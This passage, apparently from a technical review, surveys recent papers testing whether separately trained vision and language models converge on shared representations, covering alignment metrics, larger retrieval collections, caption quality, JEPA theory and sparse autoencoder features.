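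*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, whereas the neighbour score is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that does not compare the distances themselves. For each model, it connects all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links, then calculates the fraction of links that the two models share. In the example, the photographs form the chain beagle–wolf–cat–bus–tram and the captions form wolf–cat–beagle–bus–tram. They share two of four links, so the score is 0.5.

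On real models, this global score also rises with model capacity after calibration. The trend flattens when You and colleagues also require the lengths of the shared links to agree. But at their strictest setting, a 1% difference in length reduces a link's weight to almost zero. Very few separately trained models could match that closely, even within one modality, so the tolerant settings are more informative.

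### Larger collections

The most serious challenge to convergence is that it may not extend to fine detail. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original 1,024 queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the score between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1. Scores for pairs of models within one modality stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

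In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may just be another car. Among millions of items, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues let k, the number of neighbours compared, grow to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable. The original test, with 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, had therefore measured only coarse agreement, at about the 1% level. The remaining score of 0.008 is over ten thousand times the chance level for 15 million items, so the agreement is not due to chance, but it covers very little of the fine structure.

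Captions leave out pose and much else, so missing information could explain the drop. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models, as measured by RSA, which compares the ordering of all distances. Agreement was highest, at 0.75, when the researchers kept only the three strongest directions of variation, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Even 500 words can't describe every visual detail, so missing information may still cause some of the gap. But the plateau makes it unlikely that longer captions alone would close it.

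A real image can also match several captions, and a caption several images. Koepke and colleagues found that adding more captions per image, or more images per caption, lowered the score. They attribute this partly to the measure, because an image's nearest neighbour may be another picture of the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour belongs to a different picture. The score stayed stable under a version of the measure that allows for this, so the drop is a weaker objection to convergence than the loss of fine detail.

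### Newer models and better captions

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models. Recent models did not continue the trend on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Extrapolating from the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than using the newer models' average would have (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). The trend partly continued on two older benchmarks of text prediction and common sense.

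The choice of captions explains some of this. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. They correlated alignment with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| CC3M, short and generated | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
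| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, summarised to about 10% of the length | 0.59 |

The last row suggests that how cleanly captions describe the picture matters more than their length. Alignment also correlated with performance on science questions (0.73), but not significantly with performance on mathematics problems. This makes sense if the common structure is mainly knowledge about things that can appear in pictures.

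Scores are higher with good captions. On COCO and DOCCI, pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. The two halves of CLIP or SigLIP 2 scored lower, while pairs of models of the same modality reached about 0.5. CLIP may score lower despite joint training because its loss matches each image with its own caption and doesn't directly require two images to be neighbours whenever their captions are. Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions contain most of the alignment. However, they used 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, so the objection about fine detail still applies.

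### Alignment added by training

Training adaptors between frozen vision and language models can also align them. In *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), Yoon, Yue and Kim first tested four similarity measures on captions with one altered detail. The measures separated correct captions easily from unrelated ones but barely from the altered ones.

JAM is a pair of autoencoders that compress each model's vectors into codes of the same size. A reconstruction loss preserves the original information, and a contrastive loss pulls the codes of matching images and captions together. For DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, JAM chose the correct caption over the altered one 88% of the time when a detail had been replaced and 80% when two had been swapped. With a contrastive loss that used no altered captions, the figures were 65% and 57%. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

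JAM's gain doesn't show that the models were aligned before its adaptors were trained. The adaptors have several hidden layers and learn from matched pairs, so they can build a shared representation from any activations that contain the necessary information. Some of the gain may not depend on the image, since the text adaptor could learn to recognise the typical wording of altered captions. SPARC's test with ten vision and text encoders has a similar limitation, because it also trained on image-caption pairs.

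### When convergence is a theorem

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) examines when separately trained models must converge. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give two views of the same thing similar vectors, while a second loss term stops it from giving everything the same vector.

Their theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, which each modality records without losing information. Each modality has its own JEPA, and the pairs of views used in training must connect the same world states, with the same probabilities, in every modality. If the best solution is also unique up to rotation, the JEPAs learn the same representation up to rotation. This is because, when no information is lost, switching from images to text only relabels the states, so all the JEPAs solve the same problem.

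The result therefore depends heavily on its assumptions, and captions clearly violate the assumption that no information is lost. A more practical result concerns the choice of views. Two captions of one photograph share its content but not their wording, whereas two masked versions of one caption share both. With masked versions, a model can use some of its dimensions for the wording, which no vision model can match. Balestriero and LeCun call the separate captions good views and the masked versions bad views.

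They argue that next-token prediction also supplies bad views. If h is the vector for a passage and w_y the vector for the token that follows it, the loss is

−h · w_y + log Σᵥ exp(h · wᵥ).

The first term draws the passage towards its continuation, and the second keeps it from matching every token. A passage and its continuation come from the same document, so they share a subject and an author's style. The theorem doesn't cover this loss, and Balestriero and LeCun treat poor alignment as a prediction to test.

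They first trained the same small text architecture on Flickr captions in different ways, and compared each version with a separately trained vision JEPA. The nearest-neighbour score was 0.062 when the text model was trained on two captions of the same image, 0.047 when it was trained on masked versions of one caption, and 0.042 when it was trained on next-token prediction. An untrained text encoder scored 0.010, which is chance. Untrained language models can have matching latents because they receive the same words, but that explanation doesn't apply here because the vision model receives pixels and the text model receives words.

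At a larger scale, they trained text encoders with 109 million parameters on texts about 940 million web images. These are the scores on the original Wikipedia test:

| Text model | With DINOv2 | With CLIP's vision encoder |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good views, 109M | 0.184 | 0.230 |
| JEPA with bad views, 109M | 0.088 | 0.116 |
| Next-token prediction, 109M | 0.111 | 0.146 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 | 0.206 |
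| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 | 0.210 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 | 0.159 |

The small good-view model beat language models over 600 times its size. The 109M models all trained on the same texts, so the differences between them come from the training method. The comparison with Llama and Qwen is harder to interpret because the good-view model indirectly received information from image-text training, though it never received an image. Constructing good views requires knowing which texts describe the same image, and a captioning model with a CLIP vision encoder wrote two of the three texts for each image. In a smaller test, replacing those captions with a text-only paraphrase lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. The good-view model's result is also sensitive to training settings, since a run with a different loss weight scored only 0.121.

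Balestriero and LeCun next aligned the good-view model with DINOv2 using a single rotation, fitted on 30,000 image-caption pairs. With this rotation, the correct caption ranked first among 1,000 for 48% of test images. This is better evidence of existing alignment than JAM's results, because a rotation can't change distances within either space.

Balestriero and LeCun even found the rotation without pairs. They used a method developed by Schnaus and colleagues to match the shapes of two clouds of vectors, one from images and the other from captions of different images. DINOv2 could then classify images from ten categories by comparing them with the category names. Accuracy was 86% with the good-view model and 83% with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, while guessing would give 10%. The Qwen result is some of the strongest evidence for spontaneous convergence, since neither the models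 nor the map learned from matched images and texts. But the images and captions came from the same COCO collection, so they covered a similar mix of scenes. Of the text encoders tested on a smaller set from Flickr, only good-view models did better than chance, and CLIP's did not.

### Sparse features behind the alignment

If models do converge on coarse structure, this could be because they represent the same attributes. In the model that Bangachev and colleagues propose, only the set of active attributes is common to all networks, and the vector for an input X is

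f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η.

Here Z has a one for each attribute of X, M gives the attributes' strengths, ⊙ multiplies Z and M entry by entry, the columns of A are the attributes' directions, and η is noise.

Vision and language models could agree more about which inputs are close neighbours than about distances in general. Suppose every input has 32 equally strong attributes with perpendicular directions. Two photographs that share 24 attributes then have a cosine similarity of 24/32, or 0.75, in every model, while two that share only 2 have a similarity of 0.06. An error of 0.1 in these similarities would leave the first pair close together but could completely reorder the distant pairs.

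In a comparison of 30 vision and text representations, each with its own TopK SAE, nearest-neighbour scores often showed more agreement between the sparse codes than between the original vectors. The exceptions were mostly pairs from the same modality. The higher agreement supports the view that the alignment depends on sparse attributes, because no SAE had access to another model's activations.

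Part of the gain in alignment from sparse codes could come from removing what most inputs have in common, rather than from sparsity itself. The researchers removed latents that fired on more than 10% of inputs, which discards some of this common information. In another experiment, subtracting each model's average vector improved the alignment of the original vectors for every pair of models.

Bangachev and colleagues tested whether the latents of different models are independent. The best one-to-one pairing of latents had a total similarity thousands of standard deviations above that for shuffled inputs, but with so much data, even a modest overall relationship would be highly statistically significant.

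Separate evidence from text models supports their account of noise. Language models and text-embedding models aligned better on common words, and the shortfall for rarer words grew roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. This is the pattern expected of errors from limited training data.

### From geometry to concepts

Two models can have the same nearest neighbours for every input and still have different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on identical activations from Pythia 160M, and the SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. Comparing those activations with themselves would give a nearest-neighbour score of exactly 1.

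Finding a rotation between two models' spaces doesn't identify concepts. In the spectral version of the JEPA theorem, the vectors vary equally in every direction, so any set of perpendicular axes describes this variation equally well. The rotation maps every direction in one space to a direction in the other, whether that direction represents dogs, a mix of dogs and buses, or nothing recognisable. Choosing which directions to treat as concepts requires another criterion, such as sparsity.

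Similar neighbourhoods can also arise from different concepts. In the earlier example with 100 images, one model represents only dogs and the other only grass. For an image that contains both, the nearest neighbours are the nine other dog images in the first model and the nine other grass images in the second. These two sets share seven images, so the score for this image is 7/9, or about 0.78, even though the models have no concept in common.

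A low score is just as hard to interpret. A vision model and a language model may both represent cars, but the vision model also represents pose and the language model represents make. A car's nearest neighbours among millions of other cars will then rarely match across the two models, yet a dictionary could still correctly find a latent for cars in both.
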